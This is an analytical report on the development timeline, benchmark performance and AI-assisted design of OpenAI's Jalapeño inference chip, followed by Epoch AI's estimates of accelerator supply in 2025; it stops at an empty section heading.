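| Clock starts | To tape-out (November 2025) | To planned first deployment (December 2026) | To most of the volume (late 2027) |
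|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring, about July 2024 | 16 months | 29 months | 41 months |
| Architecture concept, about November 2024 | 12 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| First RTL, about February 2025 | 9 months | 22 months | 34 months |

Google's first TPU took 15 months to reach data centres, compared with 22 months for Jalapeño on the most favourable count. The real gap is probably larger than seven months, because Google's figure includes the architecture work and Jalapeño's doesn't. But Jalapeño is a far harder chip, so a better comparison is with the two to three years that Google now needs. Jalapeño should take about 25 months from architecture concept to deployment, which is quick for a company's first chip but wouldn't be extraordinary for an experienced team at Google.

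OpenAI believes Jalapeño had the fastest ASIC development cycle ever for "high-performance advanced semiconductors", while Broadcom wrote more cautiously that it "may be the fastest". Outsiders can't check this, because companies almost never publish the date of their first RTL. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, about as long as Google's first TPU and Amazon's recent chips. It may well have been developed faster than any other chip of its size and complexity, but probably not by the factor of two that a comparison with the usual 18 to 24 months suggests.

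The nine months also end at the first tape-out, and Jalapeño has had at least two. The B0 stepping was in the factory by late August, so its layout was finished by then, as much as 18 months after the first RTL. Shan and colleagues describe B0 as an improvement, with about 25% more performance per watt and better tools for tracing what happens inside the chip, so the new stepping doesn't necessarily mean A0 had serious faults. Still, OpenAI's chip has already had one respin, while Tan boasted in September that Broadcom consistently takes Google's TPUs to production without any.

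At the usual pace of fabrication and packaging, OpenAI will get few B0 chips before the end of 2026, so the first racks will probably run on A0, with B0 following in the 2027 ramp.

### When the first chips came back

The date OpenAI received its first working chips is the least certain in the timeline. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips timeline, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026, and ChatGPT soon after. But Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had spent only three months on bring-up with actual silicon, which puts the first chips in late May.

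A May date would be normal, since it is six months after the November tape-out. Early 2026 would have required expedited manufacturing, which OpenAI could certainly afford. Meeting that date would also have been easier if the compute die went to the factory before November. That is possible, because Shan and colleagues specify that the November tape-out was of the complete packaged design.

The B0 stepping is a reason to favour the earlier date. Shan and colleagues think its better tracing probably drew on experience with A0. If the first A0 chips had arrived in late May, OpenAI would have had less than three months to test them, change the design, verify it again and send it back to the factory. A few expedited chips may have arrived early in the year, with wider testing starting in May. Or the people preparing the timeline may have used "early 2026" loosely.

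OpenAI's planned deployment comes 13 months after tape-out. Depending on which account is right, the first chips arrived roughly three to six months after tape-out, which leaves roughly seven to ten months between first chips and deployment. Nvidia took about ten months over the same stage with Rubin. OpenAI's slower pace isn't surprising, because it is new to making chips and has a new software stack, but it means that OpenAI has lost some of the time it saved before tape-out.

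### How OpenAI and its partners worked so quickly

Google's first TPU was quick to design partly because it was small and used ordinary memory, but Jalapeño has neither advantage. Tom's Hardware estimated from photographs that its compute die measures about 840 square millimetres, just under the lithography limit. The chip carries 216 GiB of HBM4, which only Nvidia and AMD had adopted earlier. TSMC makes the compute die on N3P, a refined version of its 3-nanometre process.

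Several choices did keep the work manageable:

- Jalapeño puts all its computing on one die, so the engineers didn't have to split the processor and design fast links between the parts.
- Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of the HBM. Engineers can design and test one slice thoroughly and then repeat it, although they still have to verify the network between the slices.
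- OpenAI rates the chip at 700 watts, well under the rating of a single Rubin compute die, which makes it easier to power and cool.
- The high-speed connections to other chips sit on a separate I/O die, made on the related N3E process.

Those connections are Broadcom's speciality. Tan told investors that Google keeps working with Broadcom because of its SerDes (the circuits that send data between chips at very high speed), links between dies, integration of HBM and on-chip memory, and advanced packaging. A customer that takes these parts from Broadcom can put its own engineers on the compute logic. Keeping the I/O on its own die probably made reuse even easier, since the two teams could work on separate pieces of silicon.

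Broadcom also supplied the network, including the Tomahawk 6 Ethernet switches that connect 128 chips in one rack and up to 2,048 across 16 racks. When OpenAI announced the collaboration, it said the racks would use Broadcom's Ethernet, PCIe and optical parts throughout. Nvidia's systems are hard to match partly because of its own links between GPUs, and OpenAI got a substitute for those links without designing a switch.

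Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, worked with OpenAI on the hardware around the chip. Each accelerator rack holds 16 trays of eight Jalapeños, and a rack beside it holds AMD server CPUs that send work to the Jalapeños. Celestica is also making the servers for the first deployment, according to Fortune (2026).

Futurum Group argues that all this makes the nine months hard to copy. It says a company would need Broadcom's decade of packaging experience, design tools of its own and a detailed knowledge of its AI workloads, and that without any one of these the schedule would probably stretch back towards the norm. Its main example is weak, because it is a Broadcom platform that stacks processor dies on top of each other, while Jalapeño has a single compute die beside its memory. But the general argument seems right, because the nine months covered only the new work, and a lot of the work had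 already been done.

OpenAI's engineers told the Hot Chips audience that they never started with a complete specification, but arrived at one by repeatedly measuring, checking and changing a design. They made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, which would be reckless in most chip projects. OpenAI says its own AI models shortened each round enough to make this practical. Controlled design experiments can test that claim better than a company's account of its own success. Shan and colleagues add another explanation, which is that OpenAI had a very good team and spent a lot of money.

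The second chip will be better evidence than the first of how quickly OpenAI and Broadcom can design chips. In September, Tan said it was approaching tape-out, with a third in development. OpenAI and Broadcom appear to have enough people to bring up and revise one chip while finishing the next, unlike Google at the time of TPU v3. Neither company has said when work on the second chip began, so its tape-out date alone won't show how long the design took.

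### The August benchmark

OpenAI published its first detailed measurements of Jalapeño in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of answering a request, and ran three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 and its own GPT-OSS 120B. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

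An operator can batch many users together to maximize a system's total output, or serve a few users very fast. OpenAI reported results for both. The comparison systems were Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation, for GPT-OSS, and the newer GB300, with Blackwell Ultra chips, for the other two models. Each cell below lists Jalapeño's figure first and Nvidia's second.

| Model | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Fastest complete request | Top speed for one user, tokens per second |
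|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

OpenAI also gave much larger ratios, such as 104 times the throughput of GB300 on DeepSeek R1. That ratio was measured at the highest speed per user that the GB300 could reach, where it can serve very few users at once and its total throughput is very low. The ratio is real, but hardly anyone would run a GB300 that way, so 1.5 to 1.9 is a much better summary of the chip's relative performance per watt.

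Even this lead can be explained without much clever architecture. OpenAI's specification gives Jalapeño 13.4 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) on four-bit numbers at 700 watts. Tom's Hardware lists 15 petaflops for Blackwell Ultra, which OpenAI rates at 1,400 watts for its comparison. Jalapeño therefore has about 1.8 times as much raw arithmetic per watt, slightly more than its measured lead over the GB300. It also has nearly four times the memory bandwidth per watt, with much of that advantage coming from newer memory. Blackwell Ultra leads on eight-bit numbers, with 10 petaflops to Jalapeño's 3.4, so Jalapeño's efficiency depends on models that tolerate four-bit arithmetic.

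Single-user speed is a stronger sign of good design. On DeepSeek R1 and Kimi, Jalapeño was about four times as fast as the GB300, although each Jalapeño chip has only about twice the memory bandwidth. The systems may have spread a model over different numbers of chips, which would also affect the comparison. OpenAI's explanation is that processors normally waste a lot of time waiting for data to cross the chip or the network. In Jalapeño, each core slice reads mostly from the HBM next to it, and a dedicated network handles the most common exchanges between slices.

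OpenAI produced all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in the lab but didn't run the full suite themselves. They confirmed that the models scored as well on a set of maths problems as they do on Nvidia's chips, which helps rule out speed gains that come from reduced accuracy. OpenAI invited them, and their article is very enthusiastic, but most of the useful caveats also come from them.

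The main caveat is that the test was easy. Every request stood alone, whereas a coding agent works through a long series of steps and keeps returning to a growing record of what it has done. SemiAnalysis has a second benchmark, AgentX, that imitates this kind of work, but it had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño. This is a significant gap, because OpenAI says it designed the chip with interactive agents especially in mind. A system can do well on short requests and badly on AgentX, which also tests how the software stores, moves and reuses key-value caches. The models tested were also a little old. Nvidia and AMD had already published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are larger successors to two of them.

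OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage grew further on its own frontier models, and takes this as a sign that the architecture suits bigger workloads. It hasn't published those measurements. In the public measurements, Jalapeño's lead over the same Nvidia system was smaller on Kimi K2.5 than on DeepSeek R1 in all three columns of the table, even though Kimi K2.5 is the larger model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support OpenAI's interpretation.

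OpenAI's charts for the results above have both systems producing one token at a time. Operators of Nvidia systems would normally use multi-token prediction, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. When OpenAI let the GB300 use this technique on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in peak throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in response time, according to ServeTheHome. Jalapeño kept that lead without using the technique itself, and OpenAI expects multi-token prediction to make it three to five times faster at the same efficiency.

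OpenAI based its per-watt comparison on each chip's official power rating, although Jalapeño never sustained more than 550 watts in these tests. Measured power might or might not have favoured Jalapeño, depending on how much the Nvidia chips drew. The rating also leaves out the host processors, switches and everything else in the rack. Shan and colleagues put a pair of Jalapeño racks at about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts for each of the pair's 128 chips. Their charts count all the electricity a data centre has to buy, and Jalapeño beats Blackwell on that measure too.

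### Rubin as the fairer rival

The right comparison for Jalapeño is Nvidia's Rubin generation, not Blackwell. Rubin also uses HBM4, its compute dies are made on the same TSMC process, and its first systems were reaching customers in the week that OpenAI published its results. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave reported in July that a Rubin rack does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 (Blackwell) rack did at a similarly early stage in 2025. A chip that beats Blackwell by a factor of less than two could therefore be far behind Rubin.

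Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's August results with Rubin's July results and found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt, even though only Rubin was using multi-token prediction. Output per dollar was nearly equal. This comparison is much weaker than the one with Blackwell because it combines figures from two sets of companies, each with a product to promote, and both chips were running immature software. Nvidia had not yet let SemiAnalysis publish tests of Rubin as OpenAI had for Jalapeño.

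Tan told investors that Jalapeño does its work at half the cost of a GPU, but didn't say which GPU. Jalapeño and Rubin nearly tie on output per dollar, which suggests that the claim isn't true of Rubin yet. It could become true if multi-token prediction helps as much as OpenAI expects.

People disagree about how much work the software still needs. Shan and colleagues call it "already proven" and point out that throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks. TechInsights, a firm that analyses semiconductors, calls the software's maturity a weak point. Gains that large in two weeks also suggest that the software was far from finished. Nvidia will be improving Rubin's software too, so how the two chips compared in August is weak evidence of how they will compare in 2027.

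Jalapeño's schedule is a bigger problem than the benchmark. Most of the chips will arrive in late 2027, more than a year after Rubin's first shipments, and Nvidia releases new chips yearly. OpenAI doesn't plan to sell Jalapeño, so it can make good use of the chip even when better ones exist, as long as Jalapeño is cheap to run and OpenAI can't get enough other chips. According to Tan, Jalapeño would reach full output in the first half of 2028, the same year Broadcom expects OpenAI to be deploying the chip's successor.

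## Tests of AI tools in chip design

OpenAI says its AI models made Jalapeño's nine-month path to tape-out possible. The cleanest test of this claim would be to have two equally good teams design the same chip, only one of them with AI tools, and compare how long they took. No company seems to have tried this, understandably, since one design costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have instead tested AI on parts of the job, and most of them measured the quality of the resulting circuit, which engineers summarize as power, performance and area (PPA). Better PPA is useful, but a tool can improve it without shortening the design time.

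### Google's layout method

The longest-running argument about AI in chip design concerns floorplanning, an early step of physical design. A large chip contains large components called macros, such as memory blocks, and millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros largely determine how long the wires are and where they get crowded. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google treated floorplanning as a game and trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

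The network takes in the circuit as a graph of components and connections, and places the macros on a grid one at a time. After the last macro, conventional software fills in the small cells, and only then does the layout get a score:

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The score is a rough substitute for real timing and power, which commercial tools take hours to calculate. Training makes the network more likely to repeat placements that led to good scores. Google first trained the network on blocks from earlier chips so that it wouldn't have to learn each new chip from scratch.

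Google reported that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that were at least as good as those its engineers took months to make. Google used some of the method's floorplans in the TPU it was designing at the time.

Other researchers doubted that the method was better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), after rebuilding the parts missing from Google's public code. They compared it with human layouts, a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's method generally lost to the humans and the commercial tool, and simulated annealing usually beat it on Google's own score. They also found that Google's code grouped the small cells using positions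 from a commercial tool, which Google's paper hadn't described.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many computer processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped before the network had finished learning. The test chips also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, much older than Google's. These objections are serious because learning from earlier chips was the main idea of the method. But Google didn't release its pre-trained network until 2024, so the San Diego team couldn't have tested it. *Nature*, which published the original paper, attached a warning to it in 2023 but later let it stand and added an addendum.

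Both sides may be largely right, since a network trained on Google's own blocks can be useful for the next Google chip even if it doesn't beat the best commercial software on other companies' chips. Google kept using the method, by then called AlphaChip, and said in 2024 that AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks of its Trillium TPU with wires 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts.

The dispute was mostly about layout quality, but the method became famous for taking six hours instead of months. It doesn't seem to have shortened TPU development much, since Google still needs two to three years for each chip. The chips have become harder to design since 2021, so the method may have prevented a slowdown. But floorplanning is only one step in physical design, and engineers have plenty of other work to finish before tape-out.

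### Arithmetic circuits before Jalapeño

AI has had clearer success with arithmetic circuits. They are small enough for software to check that a new version gives the same answers as the old one. An accelerator also contains thousands of copies of each, so a small saving adds up. In 2022 Nvidia researchers reported that PrefixRL, a reinforcement-learning system, had designed a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than a commercial tool's version at the same speed. Nvidia's Hopper GPU contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits of this general kind.

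Google DeepMind used a language model for a similar job in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025). The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. The researchers gave the system the code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip.

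The result was modest. The paper says that synthesis software later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished TPU would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Still, the result showed in 2025 that a language model could make a correct improvement to production chip code.

### OpenAI's circuits for Jalapeño and AMD

OpenAI published bigger results in November 2026 in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. According to *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), an account of the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Jalapeño team began using GPT-4o in early 2025. The models rewrote adders, multipliers and number-conversion logic in the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, and the low-precision arithmetic in the matrix unit. They also rearranged the pipeline, the sequence of stages a calculation passes through, so that the chip needed to store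 fewer intermediate results.

| Circuit | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| One Jalapeño multiplier | About 15% less area, and one clock cycle instead of two |
| One Jalapeño adder | About 15% less area, still two cycles |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less standard-cell area |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less standard-cell area |
| Key blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA |
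| Key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage gain in PPA |

The baseline for Jalapeño is human work. ServeTheHome reports that at Hot Chips, OpenAI's engineers also listed a 56% PPA gain over a human-designed multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. This gain and the 15% saving may describe the same circuit, since a multiplier with 15% less area and half the delay scores about 57% better on area multiplied by delay, a common way to combine the two.

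Standard-cell area counts the logic cells but not the on-chip memory, so a 10% smaller matrix unit doesn't mean a 10% smaller chip. If the matrix units' logic cells covered 30% of the die (an invented figure), the saving would be 3% of the die. OpenAI could instead use the space for more matrix units, fitting 11% more of them in the same area. OpenAI says the improved circuits let it fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. The extra units would help with prefill but do little for decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

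OpenAI says that testing of the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. The tests can show that the circuits work at the intended speed, but the area savings are still an estimate because OpenAI never built a Jalapeño with the human-designed versions. The quality of those versions matters more. An engineer with another month might have found some of the same savings, in which case the models saved a month of that engineer's time. If nobody on the team would have found them, the models improved the chip but did not shorten its development.

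The work with AMD partly addresses the question about the baseline, because AMD has designed GPUs for decades and had already heavily optimised these blocks. OpenAI's models rewrote the blocks' RTL code and used Synopsys' tools to check that the code still functioned the same way and to measure trade-offs between power, speed and area. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to the factory, and put others into the design files for later versions. A chip company wouldn't send a design to the factory with changes it didn't trust, so this is probably the strongest evidence in OpenAI's report. But 14% is the best result for particular blocks, not the average, and as 凤凰网 cautions, it doesn't mean the whole GPU improved by that much.

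OpenAI also says that the two companies made about a year's worth of normal design progress in less than five months. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) qualifies this claim with "allegedly". The claim describes how fast the blocks improved, and doesn't mean that AMD's GPU will ship seven months sooner. For that, AMD would have had to stop at the old quality target and send the chip to the factory early, and the other blocks would have had to be ready too.

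### Writing and checking whole designs

To take months off a schedule, AI has to help with the large jobs of writing the RTL and, above all, verifying it. Early benchmarks of this work were too easy. *VerilogEval* (2023), from Nvidia, has 156 short exercises, and by 2024 Nvidia's VerilogCoder agent could solve 94% of one version. The agent plans the code, runs a simulation, traces wrong signals back to their source and tries again.

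Nvidia researchers then wrote a harder test, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025). It has 783 problems by experienced hardware engineers, including ones on writing tests, debugging and reusing existing code. The best model of the time solved no more than 34% of the code-generation problems on the first try, and tasks involving reuse and verification were particularly difficult for agents. *ChipBench* (2026) used more complicated modules, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct Verilog in about 31% of cases. When the task was to write a reference model in Python, it succeeded in only about 13% of cases, and a wrong reference model can let bugs through verification.

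Those scores are now out of date. But the 2025 test came out while OpenAI was designing Jalapeño, and it suggests the public models of that year could not have done most of the chip's RTL and verification work. OpenAI also had an internal model, which may have been better.

OpenAI's November report includes a more recent test on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the model gets working RTL and tries to make the processor do more work per second. In the other, it writes the RTL from a written specification. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs with different models and budgets. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score on the first task for both cores. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship.

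All five models scored higher when they wrote a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one, the opposite of what an engineer would expect. One reason is that the new designs could leave out features, including instructions that a real customer would miss. OpenAI notes that a model could skip performance counters or some additional instructions, and that the test needs stricter requirements, an area limit and a timing check after physical synthesis.

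The startup Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, has gone further through the process. It took a 219-word specification to a finished processor layout in 12 hours, according to devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*. The core met its timing targets at 1.48 gigahertz and was about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2010. The 7-nanometre manufacturing process was simulated, so no chip has been made, and the design hasn't been checked for faults that manufacturing could reveal.

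Verkor's next version started from a Google paper about compressing the memory that language models need. BriefGlance's *AI Designs AI Chip in 80 Hours, Slashing LLM Memory Usage* reports that it produced a verified, working accelerator in about 80 hours. The accelerator runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reprogram after manufacture, so this time the design ran on real hardware, though not on custom silicon. BriefGlance says that the same work normally takes large teams months or years, but gives no measured comparison. These times are short even if a good engineer could produce better designs. But a processor core is tiny next to an accelerator with HBM, high-speed links and a large on-chip network, and verification gets harder as more parts interact.

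### What the tool makers offer

The chip-design software company Synopsys launched an AI tool called DSO.ai in 2020, and its competitor Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021. Both tools automatically search through the software settings that engineers used to adjust by hand. This replaces much of the weekly trial and error that Ghazi described, but the tools don't decide what the chip should do.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that moving the company's library of standard cells to a new process used to take about ten people most of a year. An AI system could do 92% of the cells without errors in a few days on a couple of GPUs. This saves a lot of labour, but it would get a chip finished sooner only if designers were waiting for the library.

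The newer products are agents. Cadence advertises productivity gains of up to ten times for its ChipStack agent, which writes design code and tests, runs them and debugs the failures. Ten times is the maximum, so typical gains could be much smaller, and faster work on one task doesn't necessarily lead to a much earlier tape-out. In October, OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would train a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate chip-design tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). If the model works well, it could help with many stages of chip design beyond the arithmetic circuits in OpenAI's own results.

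Hardware is harder for agents than software, according to Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme. He told a Synopsys event that the work isn't a simple loop of writing, compiling and testing code, Futurum Group reports. A coding agent can often test its code within seconds, but a chip design agent may need a long simulation or layout run to check its work, and a faster AI model doesn't shorten that run. Using more computers to test many versions at once can help.

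### Did AI halve Jalapeño's schedule?

Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, says OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the typical time. That is about right if the work took nine months instead of 18, but the time saved is much smaller if the architecture phase is included. Besides AI tools, OpenAI had experienced engineers, plenty of money and Broadcom's existing circuits.

The team also used XLS, a language that lets engineers describe hardware at a higher level than ordinary RTL. Software then generates the detailed code, so engineers can try a different pipeline or number format more quickly, even without AI. OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of its models from that of XLS, and doing so afterwards would be difficult.

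AI probably saved OpenAI some time in each round of design. But the published measurements are of smaller circuits, and they don't imply that a nine-month design would have taken 18 months without AI. The models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so OpenAI's later chips could benefit more than Jalapeño did.

### Faster software

The best evidence that AI saves time comes from kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on an accelerator. Slow kernels waste much of a chip's hardware, and every new model family needs new ones. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by its human experts. (Attention relates each token to earlier ones, while a mixture-of-experts block sends each token through only part of the model.) The AI system started from correct kernels and made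 them faster, and OpenAI checked the results on the chip.

The whole model speeds up by less than these blocks do, because they account for only part of its running time. If they took 40% of that time (again an invented figure), making them 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast would make the model 15 to 22% faster, which is still a large gain from a change that needs no new chips.

OpenAI also reports that its team used the Codex agent to bring three models that weren't in Jalapeño's original production plan to high performance within two months. OpenAI had no control group here either, but Google has reported something similar. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, the system cut the time needed to optimise a kernel for training Gemini from several months of engineering to days, and made the kernel 23% faster on average.

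Jalapeño's design probably helped. OpenAI made the movement of data explicit and its timing predictable so that an AI system could search for good ways to arrange the work. The task also suits current models because running a kernel shows quickly whether it is correct and how fast it is.

### How much of the whole path AI can remove

An example shows how much sooner a chip reaches mass production if it is designed faster. Suppose a company needs 6 months for the architecture, 18 from the first RTL to tape-out, 6 for fabrication and packaging, 6 for bring-up and 9 to reach volume production, for a total of 45 months. These figures are invented, but they are in the range of real programmes.

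If AI makes a stage of s months k times as fast, and the whole path takes T months, the share of time it saves is

s × (1 − 1/k) / T

RTL, verification and layout take 18 of the 45 months, so halving that time would save 9 months, or 20% of the total. A tool that did all of this work instantly would still leave 27 months.

The saving also depends on which parts of the 18 months AI speeds up. Suppose verification takes half of that time and the other work takes the rest, with no overlap between them, although in practice they do overlap. If AI doubles the speed of everything except verification, the company saves only 4.5 months. Generating RTL faster could even make things worse if it gives the verification team more code to check.

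An AI tool that catches a fault before tape-out could save nearly as much time as one that halves the design stage. Suppose a fault in the first silicon adds 8 months (2 to correct and recheck the design, and 6 to get new chips). A project that needs one new stepping then takes 53 months instead of 45.

| Case (invented figures) | Months to volume | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, no new stepping | 45 | |
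| Everything but verification twice as fast | 40.5 | 10% |
| RTL to tape-out halved | 36 | 20% |
| RTL to tape-out instant | 27 | 40% |
| RTL to tape-out halved, but haste causes a new stepping | 44 | 2% |
| Starting case with one new stepping | 53 | |
| AI prevents the stepping, design no faster | 45 | 15% of 53 |
| AI prevents the stepping and halves RTL to tape-out | 36 | 32% of 53 |

The fifth row shows the risk of judging AI by the tape-out date. A team that makes major changes until the day of RTL freeze, as OpenAI's did, needs very good verification. Otherwise, manufacturing a corrected version may take as much time as the team saved in design. A company can reduce the effect of that delay by paying for expedited wafers or by deploying the first version while it waits for the second.

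Developing software faster helps most when the chips are finished before their software. If half of the six-month bring-up is work on firmware, drivers and kernels that couldn't be done earlier, halving that work saves 1.5 months, or 3% of the path. The benefit is larger if the kernels are still poor when the chips reach volume, because better kernels immediately improve the performance of all the installed chips.

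The result is similar with Jalapeño's actual dates instead of the hypothetical ones. Its schedule runs about 41 months from the first hiring to the planned bulk of production. If the RTL-to-tape-out stage had taken 18 months instead of nine, and nothing else had changed, the total would have been about 50 months. The faster design would then have shortened the schedule by 18%, even if AI were credited with all nine months saved.

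A company that designs one chip after another gains more. Suppose that in the invented example the same team handles architecture, design and bring-up, and must finish one chip before starting the next. Each chip then takes the team 30 months. Halving the 18-month stage cuts this to 21 months, so the company can produce new designs about 43% more often, although each one reaches volume only 20% sooner. The company can also fix the architecture closer to the date when the chips will run, which makes it easier to guess what models will need by then.

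## How many accelerators the supply chain can make

A company that designs chips faster still needs someone to make them, and in 2026 nearly every AI chip designer wants the same wafers, memory and packaging. Outsiders can't easily find out how many accelerators those supplies allow, because TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, memory makers don't consistently report their HBM revenue, and chip designers rarely say how many chips they have sold. Analysts have to infer the numbers from revenue, prices and chip specifications. Epoch AI has published its full method, with results for 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis sells its supply models to subscribers but publishes some results, including forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

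### How Epoch AI estimates supply

Epoch AI tracks four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and three components (advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM). It estimates how much of each component the designers used in a quarter and divides that by the world's supply.

Epoch starts from the number of chips sold each quarter, which it estimates partly from the companies' reported revenue. It then dates the wafers, packaging and HBM earlier than the sale, because a chip sold in April used wafers and HBM from the winter. Epoch assumes that the factory finished the logic wafer 10 weeks before the sale and packaging began 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch assigns 10/13 of the wafers to the previous quarter, along with about two-thirds of the packaging and HBM.

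Amazon's Trainium2 shows the effect. Epoch estimates that Amazon received 335,000 of the chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the following quarter. The number that entered packaging in late 2025 was therefore about

(1/3 × 335,000) + (2/3 × 390,000) ≈ 372,000

or 11% more than the number delivered. When output is growing, a count based only on sales understates how much of the supply chain a company is using.

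A sales count also misses chips that a company has made but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, in raw materials and half-finished or finished chips. Epoch estimates how much of this is for GPUs, divides by the cost of making one, and adds the result to the components Nvidia used. It also adds roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia had already made when export controls stopped it from selling them to China.

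The next step converts chips into components:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Epoch puts die yields at 50–85% on advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. Packaging yields are 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version that Blackwell uses. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the processor and the memory inside it.

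Epoch needs a different method to estimate the total supply of each component.

| Component | How Epoch estimates world supply | Estimate for late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | TSMC's N3 revenue divided by a price of $17,000–22,000 per wafer | 400,000 from TSMC in the quarter, at $20,000 each |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' year-end capacity figures, joined by straight lines | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at year-end |
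| HBM | A supplier's HBM revenue divided by its market share | $11.2 billion in the quarter |

Depending on the wafer price alone, the N3 estimate ranges from about 364,000 to 471,000. For HBM, Epoch relies on occasional disclosures, such as SK Hynix's statement that HBM made up 40% of its memory-chip (DRAM) revenue in late 2024, and on another firm's estimates of market share. It therefore trusts its annual HBM totals more than its quarterly ones. To reflect all these uncertainties in its results, Epoch repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from each range.

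SemiAnalysis put TSMC's N3 shipments in 2025 at about 1.19 million wafers, and Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to 8% more, 1.28 million. Epoch thinks its fixed price may explain the difference, since dividing by too low a price overstates the number of wafers. Its packaging estimates are also close to those of other analysts. For example, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch estimates 187,000. This agreement is slightly less reassuring because the trade site SemiWiki supplied both some of Epoch's capacity figures and some of the estimates Epoch checks its results against.

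### Who used the supply in 2025

In 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. The table gives each designer's share, with Amazon's packaging share worked out from the total.

| Designer | CoWoS packaging (Epoch) | HBM (Epoch) | HBM (TrendForce, as cited by Epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% | 68% |
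| Google | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% | 8% |

Nvidia's share of HBM was only 46% in 2024. It rose so much partly because newer chips carry more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a Blackwell Ultra has 288. Google's and Amazon's shares are probably too low because Epoch can't see the inventories that their manufacturing partners hold.

The scarcest component changed from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter. After TSMC expanded that capacity, they used 84% in the last quarter. Their share of HBM reached 97% that quarter. That figure depends heavily on when Nvidia bought the memory in its inventory, but SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, so memory was certainly scarce. Logic wafers were not yet a serious constraint. Epoch believes Apple alone used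 more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together.

### Everyone moves to N3

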